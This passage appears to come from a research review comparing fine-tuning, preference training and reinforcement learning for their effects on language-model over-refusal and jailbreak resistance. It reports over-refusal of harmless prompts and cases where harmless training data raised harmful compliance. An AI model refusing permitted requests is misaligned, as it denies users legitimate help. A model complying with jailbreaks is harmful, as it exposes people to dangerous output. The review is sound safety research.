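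OLMo's developers published versions of the model from successive stages of training, which allows a comparison between training methods. After supervised fine-tuning, β₂ was +0.092, meaning that 31 harmless demonstrations raised the odds of harmful compliance by about 37%. After DPO, β₂ was −0.011, not significantly different from zero, and after further reinforcement learning it was −0.012.

Dai and Patel call preference training the critical stage. The spillover did disappear during the DPO stage, but that stage used new data as well as a new loss, so the result doesn't show that the loss removed it. A second round of supervised training on similar data might have had the same effect. The result also comes from a single model family.

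We also can't assume that fine-tuning has the same effect as examples in a prompt, though results from prompting can suggest what to test in training. Harmless demonstrations in the prompt made Llama-3.1-8B refuse harmful requests more often, but Guo and colleagues found that fine-tuning all its parameters on 100 harmless examples removed most of its refusals. Kim and Kim's results, by contrast, were similar in both settings. When they put refusals in the prompt instead of the training data, Llama-3.1-8B answered 81% of XSTest's harmless prompts after seeing refusals that only gave reasons, and 52% after seeing refusals that also apologized.

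### Which methods have been compared directly

Kim and Kim's comparison of reasons and apologies is the best controlled, because the prompts and training settings stayed the same and the result held in several model families. The controlled test of safe completions supports the claim that rewarding safe output improves replies to dual-use requests, but it comes from only one developer and doesn't cover jailbreaks. This reward may also make any spread of compliance less dangerous. The severity ratings are consistent with that, but nobody has tested it by adding borderline training to one of two otherwise identical models.

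The claim that preference training limits the spread of compliance has less support. In the EVOREFUSE experiment, borderline examples weakened refusal of jailbreaks more with preference training than with supervised training, the opposite of what the OLMo result suggests. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) also argues that DPO's loss is poorly suited to teaching refusal.

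Reinforcement learning has no clear advantage over supervised training. In Xue and colleagues' experiment, training Llama 3 on closely matched harmless prompts reduced over-refusal about equally with both methods. Attack success rose more with reinforcement learning, but the model trained that way was less safe to begin with.

A fair comparison would have to match the methods on how much they reduce over-refusal. A method that barely changes a model's answers to borderline prompts will also barely change its answers to harmful ones, and could look safer for that reason alone. Researchers could train the same model with each method on the same borderline and harmful prompts, save checkpoints during training, and compare jailbreak resistance between checkpoints that refuse the same share of new borderline prompts.
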